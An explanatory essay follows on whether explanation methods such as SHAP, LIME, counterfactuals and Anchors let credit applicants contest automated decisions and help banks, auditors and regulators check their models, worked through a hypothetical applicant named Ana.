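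Ana's explanation has to be short enough for her to follow, and the CJEU counts excessive detail against the company. Documentation for a regulator has to be complete enough for a specialist to test. For the 10-point deduction, Ana needs to know that new employees with debts above 40 percent lose ten points. The regulator needs the repayment records that led the bank to introduce the rule, and evidence of whom it affects. A bank that prepares one document for both will probably give Ana too much detail or the regulator too little.

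*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) tries to turn legal duties to explain AI into technical requirements. A legal expert grouped the Act's provisions by criteria including who receives an explanation and what it explains. For each duty, the team then marked faithfulness to the model, robustness and low complexity as mandatory, desirable or unspecified, and ranked explanation methods by how well they match. The ranking can help a developer rule out unsuitable methods, but it covers only the content and general clarity of explanations. It does not cover how an organisation presents them, which made a large difference in the experiments with readers.

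### What lawyers make of the methods

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Beretta and colleagues (2026) showed legal experts explanations of an automated credit decision, then used a questionnaire and follow-up interviews to ask whether the explanations would comply with the GDPR. The experts' positions ranged from scepticism to optimism, and the researchers couldn't say that any of the methods complied with the law. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and wanted more information. Some had gaps in their technical knowledge, so part of their difficulty may have come from unfamiliar displays. But an applicant refused credit would have the same difficulty, and would usually lack legal training as well.

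The study's recommendations to developers cover the choice, content and presentation of explanations, as well as technical risks and end users' needs. The legal points it lists as unsettled include contestability, intellectual property and how much transparency is enough. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since addressed the conflict between transparency and trade secrets, but it set no threshold that a developer could build into software.

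Górski argues that better software wouldn't solve the problem, because technical explanations describe how a decision was produced and don't justify it. When a judge decides a case, people expect reasons based on the facts and the law, not a record of the judge's neurons firing. Likewise, a court that relies on an expert's report can't just write that the expert has decided. Górski wants banks to justify their decisions to applicants in the same way, by setting out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules and connecting them in an argument. *An uninterpretable right* reaches a similar conclusion and names counterfactuals among the methods that fail to connect statistical inference with legal justification.

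The criticism applies to Ana's chart, which shows −11 for time in the job but gives no reason for counting it. European guidelines on automated decisions, which Górski quotes, already recommend that organisations explain why they consider the categories of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision.

However, the analogy with judges has a weakness. A higher court can overturn a judgment whose written reasons don't support the result, so judges have reason to mean what they write. But a bank could attach a respectable argument to any refusal, even one its model reached in another way. Górski suggests that language models could write these justifications, constrained by logical rules written by experts. The CJEU requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", so a persuasive justification would fail if the model hadn't followed it, even if it described good banking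 practice throughout.

A bank therefore needs both parts. It can test a statement such as "debts above 40 percent lower new employees' scores by ten points" by running altered applications through the model. It can justify the rule only if someone recorded the supporting evidence when the bank built the model. That record belongs in the documentation for the regulator, and without it the loan officer who answers Ana's request will have to invent a reason.

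## Whether an explanation lets a person contest a decision

If Ana complains, the loan officer who reviews the refusal will need a reason to think it was wrong, and an explanation might supply one. For example, if the bank told her that higher debts would have helped her application, she could reply that no sensible lender works that way.

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes the reasoning behind this hope. People learn from an explanation what a model does, then use common sense to judge whether that is acceptable. In the best-known example, researchers found that a model for predicting complications from pneumonia treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because asthma patients monitored their breathing, came to hospital earlier and got faster treatment. But a hospital that trusted the model might have delayed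 that treatment. In another example, LIME showed that a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background.

Selbst and Barocas doubt that common sense is reliable enough to judge whether a model's reasons are valid. While writing about the classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies, they disagreed about which animal appeared in the snow until they looked it up, so the explanation would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped. Common sense also doesn't help when a pattern is merely strange. If the pneumonia model had relied on skin cancer, even experts would have struggled to say whether it had made a mistake or found a real pattern. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns nobody expected, so a lender can always reply that an odd reason is valid.

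Both examples also concern the model in general, whereas Ana has to show that the bank's model was wrong about her. The asthma finding gave researchers a reason to fix the model, but it didn't identify which patients the model had been wrong about.

### Four levels of error

Freiesleben and colleagues start by defining what it means for a decision to be wrong. Suppose the bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and accepts anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90 percent. They distinguish three decisions about Ana:

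with hindsight: approve if she would in fact repay

on the evidence: approve if P(repays | her true features) > 0.9

actual: approve if the model's estimate, from the figures in her file, is > 0.9

These can all differ. If only 60 percent of people with Ana's features repay, refusing her is right on the evidence, even if she would have been one of the 60 percent. Comparing the decisions gives four levels of contestability, with the best grounds for a challenge at the top:

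| Level | What is wrong | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | Ana would have repaid | facts the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | her true features justify an approval | wrong figures in her file, or equally good models that disagree |
| Somewhere contestability | the model decides wrongly about someone similar | a counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with sound intuition |
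| Somewhere inaccuracy | the model's estimate is off for someone similar | a LIME coefficient that conflicts with sound intuition |

The top two levels give the bank a reason, by its own standards, to reverse the refusal. The bottom two don't, because almost every model is wrong about some people.

### Why an absurd explanation proves so little

Freiesleben and colleagues found a counterfactual in German credit data where the model refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Most people would say that two such similar applications deserve the same decision. If so, one of the model's two decisions is wrong. But the wrong one could be the approval of the larger loan, in which case the applicant has no grounds for complaint.

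They prove that this holds in general and illustrate it with an invented example. Each person has one feature between 0 and 1, which equals their chance of repaying, and the lender should approve everyone above 0.5. A faulty model instead approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. Someone at 0.2 is refused and learns that they would have been approved at 0.26. They have discovered a real error, because the model should also refuse people at 0.26, but their own refusal was correct.

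The German example is also more extreme than anything Ana is likely to see. The researchers picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. Their model classified only 68 percent of the test cases correctly, while approving everybody would have been correct about 70 percent of the time. A close counterfactual isn't suspicious in itself, since any threshold separates nearly identical people. The bank approves an applicant with Ana's income and job history at 38 percent debt and refuses one at 38.1 percent.

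A LIME coefficient that points the wrong way is even weaker evidence. In the invented model, the estimated chance of repaying falls as the feature rises from 0.5 to 0.7, although the true chance rises. LIME would correctly show this falling slope to a person at 0.6. The model's estimates in this range are wrong. At 0.55, it gives a 90 percent chance instead of 55 percent. But it still correctly approves everyone in the range.

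The theorem for LIME also requires a fit close enough that the average squared error is smaller than the variance the suspicious feature contributes to LIME's formula. Otherwise the odd sign could come from the poor fit. With independent features and a fit as loose as the median one in Patel's census experiment, a single feature would have to account for about five sixths of the variance the formula captured. The theorem also assumes that all the altered copies are close to the person, but LIME's default settings for tables draw them from the whole range of the data.

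Anchors, a later method from the inventors of LIME, finds a short rule that almost guarantees the model's decision for similar people. Ana's rule might be "debt payments above 40 percent and less than two years in the job". Suppose she believes a lender should approve anyone with debt payments below 45 percent. If she is right, the model makes mistakes for people who fit both rules, and by the theorem there is an error somewhere near her.

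That conclusion could be stronger. Ana's own debts are at 42 percent, so if her rule has no exceptions, the bank was wrong to refuse her in particular. Freiesleben and colleagues avoid this result in their counterexample by choosing a person whom the opposing rule doesn't cover. But even when the rule does cover the person, someone who could prove it wouldn't need an Anchor, because the refusal alone would contradict the rule.

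They give no theorem for SHAP. In a footnote, they say that a counterfactual version of it can't reliably show even a nearby inaccuracy, because it depends heavily on the model's output for people far from the person whose decision is being explained.

### When equally good models disagree

Suppose the bank had trained its model on past loans instead of writing the formula by hand. Training involves choices that the data don't determine, such as the random seed. Other reasonable choices might have produced a model that predicts repayment equally well but subtracts only 0.8 points per percentage point of debt and has no special deduction. Ana would then score 36 − 33.6 + 2 = 4.4 and get the loan. Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models give the same person different decisions.

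Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell applicants how much such models disagree about them. Say the bank trains 100, of which 30 approve Ana and 70 refuse her. If the evidence justifies an approval, 70 of the models are wrong about her. If it justifies a refusal, 30 are wrong. Either way, the estimated share of models that misjudge her is at least 30 percent:

P(a randomly drawn model misjudges Ana) ≥ min(share approving, share refusing) = min(0.3, 0.7) = 0.3

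This depends on several assumptions. The figures in Ana's file must be correct. The 100 models must be random draws from the process that produced the bank's own model, with the same data and standard of accuracy, and the bank must not choose them with her case in mind. The bank must also have no good reason to think its own model is better than the others. Since the 100 models are only a sample, the share of all such models that would approve her could easily be anywhere from 21 to 39 percent.

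The theorem shows that a model drawn at random, before anyone knows what it decided, has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about Ana. Applying that figure to a refusal the bank has already issued requires a further assumption, for instance that each of the 100 models is equally likely to be right about her. If 70 models had approved Ana and the bank had used one of the 30 that refused her, the formula would still give 30 percent, although her case would be much stronger. If all 100 had refused her, it would give zero, even though they could all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

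Freiesleben and colleagues count predictive multiplicity as evidence that can justify reversing a decision. But approval by 30 models out of 100 is too weak to justify a reversal, because the bank could fairly answer that most of its models agree with the refusal. The split is a good reason for a loan officer to examine Ana's file, and a majority in her favour would be a good reason to give her the loan.

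No applicant can work out these numbers alone, and to calculate them the bank would have to train many models that all meet its accuracy and fairness standards. People sometimes notice the effect when a scoring company changes its model. A paper from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, cites reports that SCHUFA's new score can change people's ratings without a visible change in how they pay their bills. That doesn't prove that either rating is wrong, since the old and new models may not be equally accurate.

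### A wrong figure in the file

Now suppose that Ana's debt payments are really 37 percent of her income, and the bank has recorded 42. A loan that she has already paid off, with instalments of €150 a month, would explain the difference. Her correct score is 36 − 37 + 2 = 1, so she should have been approved. Whether she discovers this depends on what the bank sends her:

| What the bank sends | What Ana can notice |
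|---|---|
| "We would have approved you with three years in your job." | nothing, since she has been there for one year |
| "We would have approved you with an income of €50,000." | nothing, since she earns €36,000 |
| "We would have approved you with debt payments at 38 percent." | her payments are already lower than that |
| "We recorded an income of €36,000, debt payments of €1,260 a month and one year in your job." | the payments are €150 too high |

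Only one of the three counterfactuals exposes the error, and the bank can't tell which one because it doesn't know there is an error. Huang and Grote describe a similar case, in which a bank has the wrong debt ratio on file for a mortgage applicant called Aisha. They conclude that the bank should simply show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct.

Seeing the recorded data can help Ana find an error, but to learn whether the error matters, she also needs to enter the right figure and see the result. If her true figure were 39 percent, none of the counterfactuals would reveal the mistake. The list of recorded figures would, but her corrected score would be −1 and the bank would still refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend both access to the recorded data and a limited number of what-if queries.

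Their theorem for this case assumes that the model decides correctly when it has the right data. Ana doesn't have to prove this, because the bank couldn't dispute it without questioning the model it uses to refuse people. She does have to prove what the correct data is. That is easy if she has a letter confirming that she has paid off a loan, but harder if the bank has used the court record of someone with the same name.

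SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, according to the consumer federation vzbv, so if one record in a hundred contained a mistake, 680,000 people would be affected. Members of the Bundestag told the government that, according to vzbv, people often have difficulty getting wrong entries corrected. SCHUFA has also offered a score simulator on its website for exploring what-if scenarios, but the Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, notes that it uses only some of the criteria.

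### Evidence the model never considered

A decision can also be wrong when the data are correct and the model uses them well. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating. Her text may closely resemble the work of students who cheated, so the accusation is reasonable given the text alone. But she can show her professor early drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history. The researchers call this overruling evidence because it would change the decision if the decision-maker considered it.

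Ana might also have relevant information that the bank's form doesn't ask for. Perhaps she worked for her previous employer for nine years and left only because the company closed. The bank's formula treats her like anyone else with one year in a job, and no query can correct this because the form has no box for earlier jobs. No model at the bank includes this fact, so a loan officer must judge how much it matters. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that this reverses the usual roles, because Ana has to explain why the fact makes her more likely to repay.

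They support the idea with a theorem. If a lender had ideal models, considering extra features would never increase the expected number of wrong decisions. This is true for a lender that approves anyone more likely than not to repay, but it can fail with a stricter threshold. For example, a bank that requires a 90 percent chance of repayment has 200 applicants, of whom 92 percent will repay. It approves them all and makes 16 mistakes. New evidence then divides them into 100 people with a 99 percent chance of repaying and 100 with an 85 percent chance. The bank now refuses everyone in the weaker group, including 85 people who would have repaid. Counting the one default in the stronger group, it makes 86 mistakes.

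The bank is still better off by its own standards, because a 90 percent threshold means that it would rather lose nine good loans than make one bad one. So the principle of using all the evidence still holds, but it doesn't guarantee fewer wrongful refusals. Applicants will also submit mostly evidence that helps them, and the bank will have to decide what to infer when someone doesn't send a document.

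### Decisions that discriminate

The four levels leave out one of the most important reasons to contest a decision, which is that a model can be statistically right and still treat someone unlawfully. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such ethical objections aside, while Huang and Grote begin with them. Counterfactuals help most with these objections. "You would have been offered an interview if you had been white" may be enough on its own to contest the decision, because the employer had no right to consider race.

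A Finnish case that predates both papers shows how strong such evidence can be. In July 2015, the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man who wanted to buy building materials online. It first told him that it didn't have to justify its decision, then cited a score from an outside company. He turned to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the score depended on factors such as his age, gender, mother tongue and place of residence, and that the company hadn't looked at his income. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

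The national discrimination tribunal prohibited the practice and imposed a conditional fine of €100,000. EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* dates the decision to 21 March 2018, more than two and a half years after the refusal. Men in Finland did default more often than women, so the score may have been statistically sound. The two counterfactuals showed that the decision depended on the man's personal characteristics, which was a better argument than any claim about accuracy. But the lender hadn't volunteered the counterfactuals, which came from an official investigation.

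Software that searches for recourse looks for features that a person can change, so it would be unlikely to find counterfactuals that support a discrimination claim. Those mostly involve features that a person can't easily change, such as race, gender and age. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual can't be expected to serve both purposes.

Checking for discrimination also takes many counterfactuals. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were white or a man, but accept her if she were a white man. There are three combinations of changes to check with two features, 31 with five, and 1,023 with ten. The check works directly only if the feature is one of the model's inputs. If a bank doesn't record ethnicity but uses postcodes that correlate with it, an applicant can't change her ethnicity on the form to see whether the decision changes.

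Some claims need more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and employers rejected him after a personality test. The counterfactual "you would have got an interview with a better test result" was essential to his case. But he also had to show that the illness affected his test result and that it didn't affect his work, which he could do with good reports from earlier jobs. An applicant who couldn't show both might be unable to use the same counterfactual.

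### Enough for a review or enough for a reversal

The two papers also set different standards of proof. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should make a bank reverse its decision, while Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence of a possible serious error to trigger a review. By that lower standard, even an absurd explanation might be useful. If the bank's letter tells Ana that she would have been approved if she had asked for a larger loan, a loan officer ought to look into it, although the letter doesn't prove that she should get the money.

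Huang and Grote give an invented example of how an explanation can start a successful challenge. A hospital's model predicts that a patient, Yaojun, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and according to the counterfactual, he wouldn't be if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so this makes sense for most people. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that leaves him with too much iron. In the terms of the other paper, his diagnosis is overruling evidence. He can work out from the counterfactual that he should bring up his diagnosis, if he knows enough about nutrition and his illness to make the connection. The counterfactual alone doesn't show that the prediction is wrong.

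The papers differ on how willing the decision-maker is to help. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want the same thing, since a bank gains by lending to people who will repay. Huang and Grote call the relationship adversarial, because the organisation could lose trust or face legal claims if its errors are exposed. Ana's bank could fit either description, since it would probably be willing to correct her debt figure but less willing to help her prove that its formula discriminates.

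### Repeated queries and a case worker

For this reason, Huang and Grote want applicants to choose the counterfactuals themselves. An applicant could query the model several times, which would also stop the operator from showing only the counterfactuals that suit it. But Ana may not know what to ask, and might use all her queries to test higher incomes when the problem is a paid-off loan.

They therefore propose a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and the type of decision. The case worker might first go through Ana's file with her, which takes no queries, then enter the corrected debt figure, and only then test features such as her age. In Behm's case, someone with this experience could have known to ask about the personality test.

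Huang and Grote acknowledge the proposal's drawbacks. Case workers need to be paid. The bank has to limit queries to protect private data and its model, and these limits make it easier to miss the error. People who learn how a model works can game it, and those who are already well off are usually better placed to do so. The proposal also holds automated decisions to a higher standard than society generally applies to human ones. Huang and Grote don't say how much expense would be reasonable.

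Stewart (2026) works out a similar proposal in more detail in *Beyond Explanation*. Anyone who receives an adverse decision could ask for access within 30 days and would get 50 queries. The organisation would have to run them on the version of the model that made the decision. Standard tests for legally protected characteristics would take 10 to 15 queries, and the person could use the rest to test their own suspicions. In one invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42, below the required 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, even though her age was not an input to the model.

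A company could cheat by giving fairer answers to test queries than to real applications, as carmakers have cheated on emissions tests. Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks. Nobody has yet tried the scheme on real applicants, so its benefits and drawbacks are unknown.

Queries also can't settle an objection to the rule itself. Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, a November 2026 submission to Hong Kong's banking regulator, gives an invented example. A bank refuses Mei Lau a loan because it ignores income from any contract that the client can end at less than 90 days' notice, and hers requires only 30. She accepts that the calculation is correct, but asks why such income should count as zero. She needs a reply from whoever is responsible for the rule, not more access to the model. Ana would too if she objected to the 10-point deduction.

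### What happens in real challenges

Stewart also collected 168 legal and regulatory disputes about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had been resolved. People who had at least some evidence about how the system behaved won 101 of 109 cases, or 93 percent. Those without such evidence won one of 11. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. Among people with evidence, the success rate was 94 percent after a detailed explanation, 92 percent after a partial one and 94 percent after none. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

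These numbers fit the argument of both 2026 papers, but they can't show that access to evidence causes people to win. Lawyers rarely take cases they can't prove, and people with strong cases are more likely to get evidence in the first place. One person did all the coding, and the number of cases differs slightly between tables. The coding may also have exaggerated the gap. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded some access if the person could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and none if the claim stayed general. General claims are harder to win, regardless of why they are general.

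The successful cases also differed greatly from a complaint by one loan applicant. Government agencies and well-resourced public interest groups brought 85 of the resolved cases and had evidence in all of them. In 2023, for example, the US employment discrimination agency obtained a $365,000 settlement from the tutoring company iTutorGroup because results from many applicants showed that its software filtered out older people. Eric Loomis had only his own case when he challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing. He couldn't check his score or compare it with other defendants' scores, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016.

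There is less evidence about ordinary appeals that never reach a court. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) examined 27 appeals from an e-commerce business. In 19 of them, reviewers had overturned the original decision, but the cases were a test set for software, so they don't show how often appeals usually succeed. Reviewers had taken an average of 4.9 investigative steps in the overturned cases, compared with 2.0 in the others. More thorough reviews may uncover more errors, or reviewers may do more checking before they reverse a colleague's decision. Either way, Ana's chances probably depend on whether the loan officer opens her file and checks the figures, as well as what the bank's letter tells her.

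## What operators and auditors gain from explanations

Ana has one explanation of one decision, while the bank's staff can produce an explanation for every application on file, run the model on any figures they like, and look up which borrowers repaid. In practice, people with this kind of access are the main users of explanation methods.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who didn't yet use explanation tools, and the others described how their organisations used them. Feature scores were by far the most common type of explanation, and Shapley values were the most common kind of feature score. The main readers were the engineers who had built the model, followed by experts such as loan officers and content moderators.

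One company in the study helped lenders explain credit models. Before a launch, risk analysts reviewed the SHAP scores to check that the model relied on the features a person would use. Loan officers could also see the scores, but applicants couldn't. The company hoped eventually to give applicants sentences such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age", which would have the same baseline problem as the insurers' 40 percent.

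Interviewees had several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. The scores often contradicted what experts expected, sometimes because the model had learned a correlation with no causal basis. An engineer can investigate such a score, but a customer would probably take it as the reason for the decision. Some explanations also took too long to compute or risked exposing private data. Most of the organisations that described their use of the tools belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit concerned with good practice, so they were probably keener on transparency than is typical.

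Later surveys suggest that the use of explanation methods is common but uneven. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, 81 percent of those using AI used some explanation method and 64 percent used SHAP. Of the 340 financial firms worldwide that answered a similar question for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), half used explanation methods, 27 percent didn't, and the rest were unsure or thought the question didn't apply. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that use has fallen, because the British figure leaves out firms without AI and the global sample includes many fintechs. The percentages also don't show who reads the explanations.

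Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did ask who the explanations were for. Of 34 people who had used post-hoc methods, 62 percent intended their explanations for machine learning specialists, 50 percent for experts in other fields and 29 percent for non-experts. Only three people named regulatory compliance as a goal. About 70 percent of respondents worked in universities, so the survey is weak evidence about banks. Its results fit the earlier interviews, except that experts in other fields are now a close second to machine learning specialists.

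### What thousands of SHAP scores show together

Suppose a developer at Ana's bank computes SHAP scores for 5,000 past applications, always with the same baseline. The usual summary is the average size of each feature's share, ignoring its sign:

importance of feature j = (1/n) × sum over applicants i of |φⱼ(xᵢ)|

This ranks the features, but a plot is more informative. The developer draws one dot per applicant, with the debt percentage on the horizontal axis and the SHAP share for debt on the vertical axis. If the baseline is the applicant with €44,000, 30 percent and four years, the dots fall along a line that drops one point for each percentage point of debt. Above 40 percent, they split into two parallel lines five points apart, and everyone on the lower line has been in their job for less than two years.

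Ana's −17 is one dot on the lower line. Many rules could have produced that number, but the 5,000 dots together make the deduction easy to see. If the developer switches to the baseline applicant who earns €60,000, every dot moves up by 8 and the pattern stays the same. The same switch changed the main reason on Ana's chart from debt to income, but it hardly matters here because the developer is comparing applicants with one another.

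Averaging also reduces random noise. If sampling puts each score off by about 2 points, the average over 10,000 applicants will be off by about 0.02, provided the errors are independent. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the scores share, such as those from impossible combinations of features. The theorems on complex models still apply to any finite set of explanations. But the developer knows what type of model the bank uses and can run it to check a suspicion, so a misleading plot wastes only an afternoon.

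**Data leaks.** A leak is information in the training data that the bank won't have when it makes a real decision. Suppose the training files include the number of reminder letters sent to each borrower. The developer could find the problem like this:

1. Compute SHAP scores for past cases that the model didn't see in training.
2. Rank the features by average size. Reminder letters come first, far ahead of debt.
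3. Plot their shares. Borrowers with no letters gain a little, and those with one or more lose heavily.
4. Find out when the number entered the file. The bank sends reminders only after it has made the loan, so every new applicant has zero.
5. Remove the feature, retrain the model and measure its accuracy again.

Accuracy will probably fall in the last step, but the model could never have matched the earlier figure on new applicants. The fourth step requires someone who knows how the bank fills in its files, and SHAP can't do it.

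**Proxies.** Suppose the bank's model uses postcodes but not ethnicity, and an analyst has separate data on the ethnicity of past applicants. SHAP shares add up to the score's distance from the baseline, so the difference between two groups' average scores is the sum of the differences in their average shares. With invented numbers:

| Feature | Average share, group A | Average share, group B | Difference |
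|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −2 | +1 | −3 |
| Debt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time in job | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Postcode | −4 | +2 | −6 |
| Total | −7 | +3 | −10 |

The analyst can find the 10-point gap without SHAP by comparing average scores. SHAP shows that postcodes account for most of the gap, which suggests retraining the model without them. If the new model is about as accurate and the gap shrinks, the bank has little reason to keep using postcodes. If the gap stays, other features have probably replaced postcodes as proxies. An analyst using SHAP can miss a proxy that is spread over several related features, because each feature's share may look small.

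**Drift.** Applicants and data change after a model goes into use. One interviewee told Bhatt and colleagues that the team could measure how much each feature was drifting, but wanted to cross-reference this with the features that mattered most to the model. Monthly averages of SHAP shares do that. Suppose a new online form records time in the job in months instead of years, and one applicant in twenty uses it. If those applicants average six years in their jobs, the model receives an average of 72 for them instead of 6. Even ignoring the deduction, this raises the average share for the job by about 6.6 points, which someone should notice.

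SHAP can't detect a change in how people behave. If a recession makes applicants whose debts are 35 percent of their income more likely to default, their figures and SHAP shares stay the same while the model's predictions get worse. The bank finds out only from repayment records.

Averages can also hide rules that affect few people. If the 10-point deduction affects 2 percent of applicants, it adds at most 0.1 points to the average size of debt's share, so it would barely change a ranking of features even though it can decide Ana's case. Averaging also makes sense only if a feature means the same thing in every case. Another company in the interviews analysed videos of drivers' faces. Its heatmaps helped engineers review single videos, but an average over 100 million frames would have been useless, because the same pixel can show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next.

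### How data scientists read the charts

In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could find faults like these. They planted several problems in US census data used to predict who earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, the average, to imitate a careless way of filling in missing values. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for people aged 38. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company examined the model, five with SHAP and six with a readable additive model.

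Four of the eleven participants noticed something odd about age 38. Three noticed that two columns recorded the same information about education, and one noticed that a job category appeared under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the spike at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." That participant was using the readable model, so a simpler model doesn't guarantee that people will question what they see.

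Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Those with the readable model answered questions about the charts more accurately and with less effort than those with SHAP. Some participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model but about as likely as the others to consider it ready for use. Overall, about two thirds rated it closer to ready than not. More experienced participants were less likely to be misled by the altered charts.

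The participants didn't have to answer for the model afterwards, and a developer who knows the data well might have been more suspicious. Still, they were trained and had a tutorial in front of them. Part of the problem was that they trusted SHAP because it was popular. Moshkovitz and colleagues found something similar six years later. When they asked respondents why they had chosen a method, 53 percent mentioned ease of use or good documentation, 47 percent popularity and 29 percent rigorous research. Eight of the 34 hadn't checked whether their explanations were correct.

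Other professionals struggle with the charts too. State and colleagues consulted legal experts, one of whom called the SHAP plot "too difficult for me", although another thought it could at least show customers where to inquire further.

### Explanations for case handlers

A loan officer has to decide whether to follow a model that someone else built. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) examines a similar job at BMW. When a car needs a repair that the warranty doesn't cover, the company may still pay part of the bill as goodwill. A model suggests how much to contribute to labour and parts, and an assessor decides.

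The researchers added SHAP explanations and asked 23 employees about them: eleven who used the suggestions, six who built the system and six assessors, such as managers, who scrutinised it. About half preferred a text that listed the features in order and described the decision logic, and this preference was stronger among the assessors. The assessors also preferred to look at individual cases, although the researchers had expected them to want a general overview. The typical respondent agreed that the explanations increased their trust, would make them faster, and would lead them to follow the suggestion.

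That last answer is encouraging only if the suggestion is right. The study measured opinions and didn't test whether the assessors made better decisions. Haas and colleagues warn that more trust can turn into over-reliance, and they suggest monitoring whether assessors start to agree with the model too often. BMW funded the study and employed two of the researchers.

Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which making a model more transparent didn't change how willing people were to follow its predictions. Too much transparency could even lead people to follow wrong predictions by giving them too much information to take in.

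A bank could test whether explanations help its loan officers by using old files with known outcomes, but it would have to count how often the officers catch the model's mistakes, as well as their total correct decisions. Suppose the model is wrong in 20 of 100 files. Without explanations, the officers follow it in 70 of the 80 cases it got right and 12 of the 20 it got wrong, so they make 78 correct decisions. With explanations, they follow it in 78 of the cases it got right and 18 of those it got wrong, so they make 80 correct decisions. The total improves slightly, but the officers now catch only two of the model's mistakes instead of eight. If Ana's refusal is one of those mistakes, the explanation has made it harder for her to get it reversed.

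### What auditors and bank examiners ask for

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work. *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, by Damen, Wiersma and colleagues, describes how they do this for AI. They read the company's policies and the system's technical documentation, and check whether staff can explain individual outputs. They also examine logs of the system's decisions, human interventions, and changes to the model or data, and check whether the people overseeing the system have the tools, authority and expertise to overrule it. If the system has no explanation software, the auditors may have to add some, probably with outside help. Damen, Wiersma and colleagues work for Protiviti, a consulting firm, so they have an interest in that advice, but it's realistic because few auditors are programmers.

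SHAP and LIME can address only a small part of this list. Damen and colleagues acknowledge that explanations don't guarantee that decisions are legitimate, reliable or unbiased. A log showing that loan officers overruled the model in 3 of 10,000 cases would be better evidence of how human oversight works than any SHAP or LIME chart.

Bank supervisors put more weight on explanations. In the Cambridge survey, 79 percent of 125 financial regulators called explainability important or critical for their objectives, and 56 percent of regulators counted opaque models as a top risk, compared with 37 percent of firms. The paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) cites the Swiss supervisor FINMA, which points out that nobody can critically assess results that they can't understand, explain or reproduce. According to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory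 action on AI model explainability is imperative*, the paper rates credit underwriting as needing a high level of explainability and summarising documents as needing little, even if the model is complex.

Supervisors have no common, practical method for testing this, according to the BIS. With the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, it is developing Project Noor, a prototype that would let supervisors examine a bank's model with their own explanation tools. In workshops for the project, some regulators and firms said their use of explanation methods was somewhat mature but followed no standard practice, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports. Noor doesn't aim to set a standard either. Its main advantage is that supervisors would choose the method and settings themselves, instead of receiving charts that the bank had selected.

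Many banks would need help to produce good charts. In the Cambridge survey, 52 percent of the 131 AI vendors rated their financial clients' expertise in explanation tools as low or non-existent.

### What a count of errors shows

An auditor can also test a model's decisions directly, without using explanations. Damen and colleagues trained a model on German credit data and published LIME and SHAP charts for it. The LIME chart covers one applicant with an estimated 82 percent risk of being a bad loan, and lists a low checking account balance and a young age as the main reasons. The article also includes a table of results for 200 test cases, which shows that the model would have refused 59 loans, 38 of them good. It was right in 148 cases, whereas approving everyone would have been right in 165.

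Those numbers are so bad that an auditor ought to question them. In the full dataset, 30 percent of the loans are bad, so 200 random cases should include about 60 bad ones, but the table has only 35. Its rows and columns are probably swapped. If so, the model refuses 35 people, 14 of them wrongly, and approves 38 bad loans, which is slightly better than approving everybody. Either way, the table gives an auditor reasons to question the model that the charts can't, because a chart for a wrong decision looks just like a chart for a right one.

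Tests for discrimination work in a similar way. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, list the common ones. An auditor can compare groups by approval rate, by the share of good borrowers whom the model refuses, or by the share of approved borrowers who repay. These tests can conflict. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of another would repay, a model that makes no mistakes has equal error rates but unequal approval rates. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters, and explanation methods can't settle that question.

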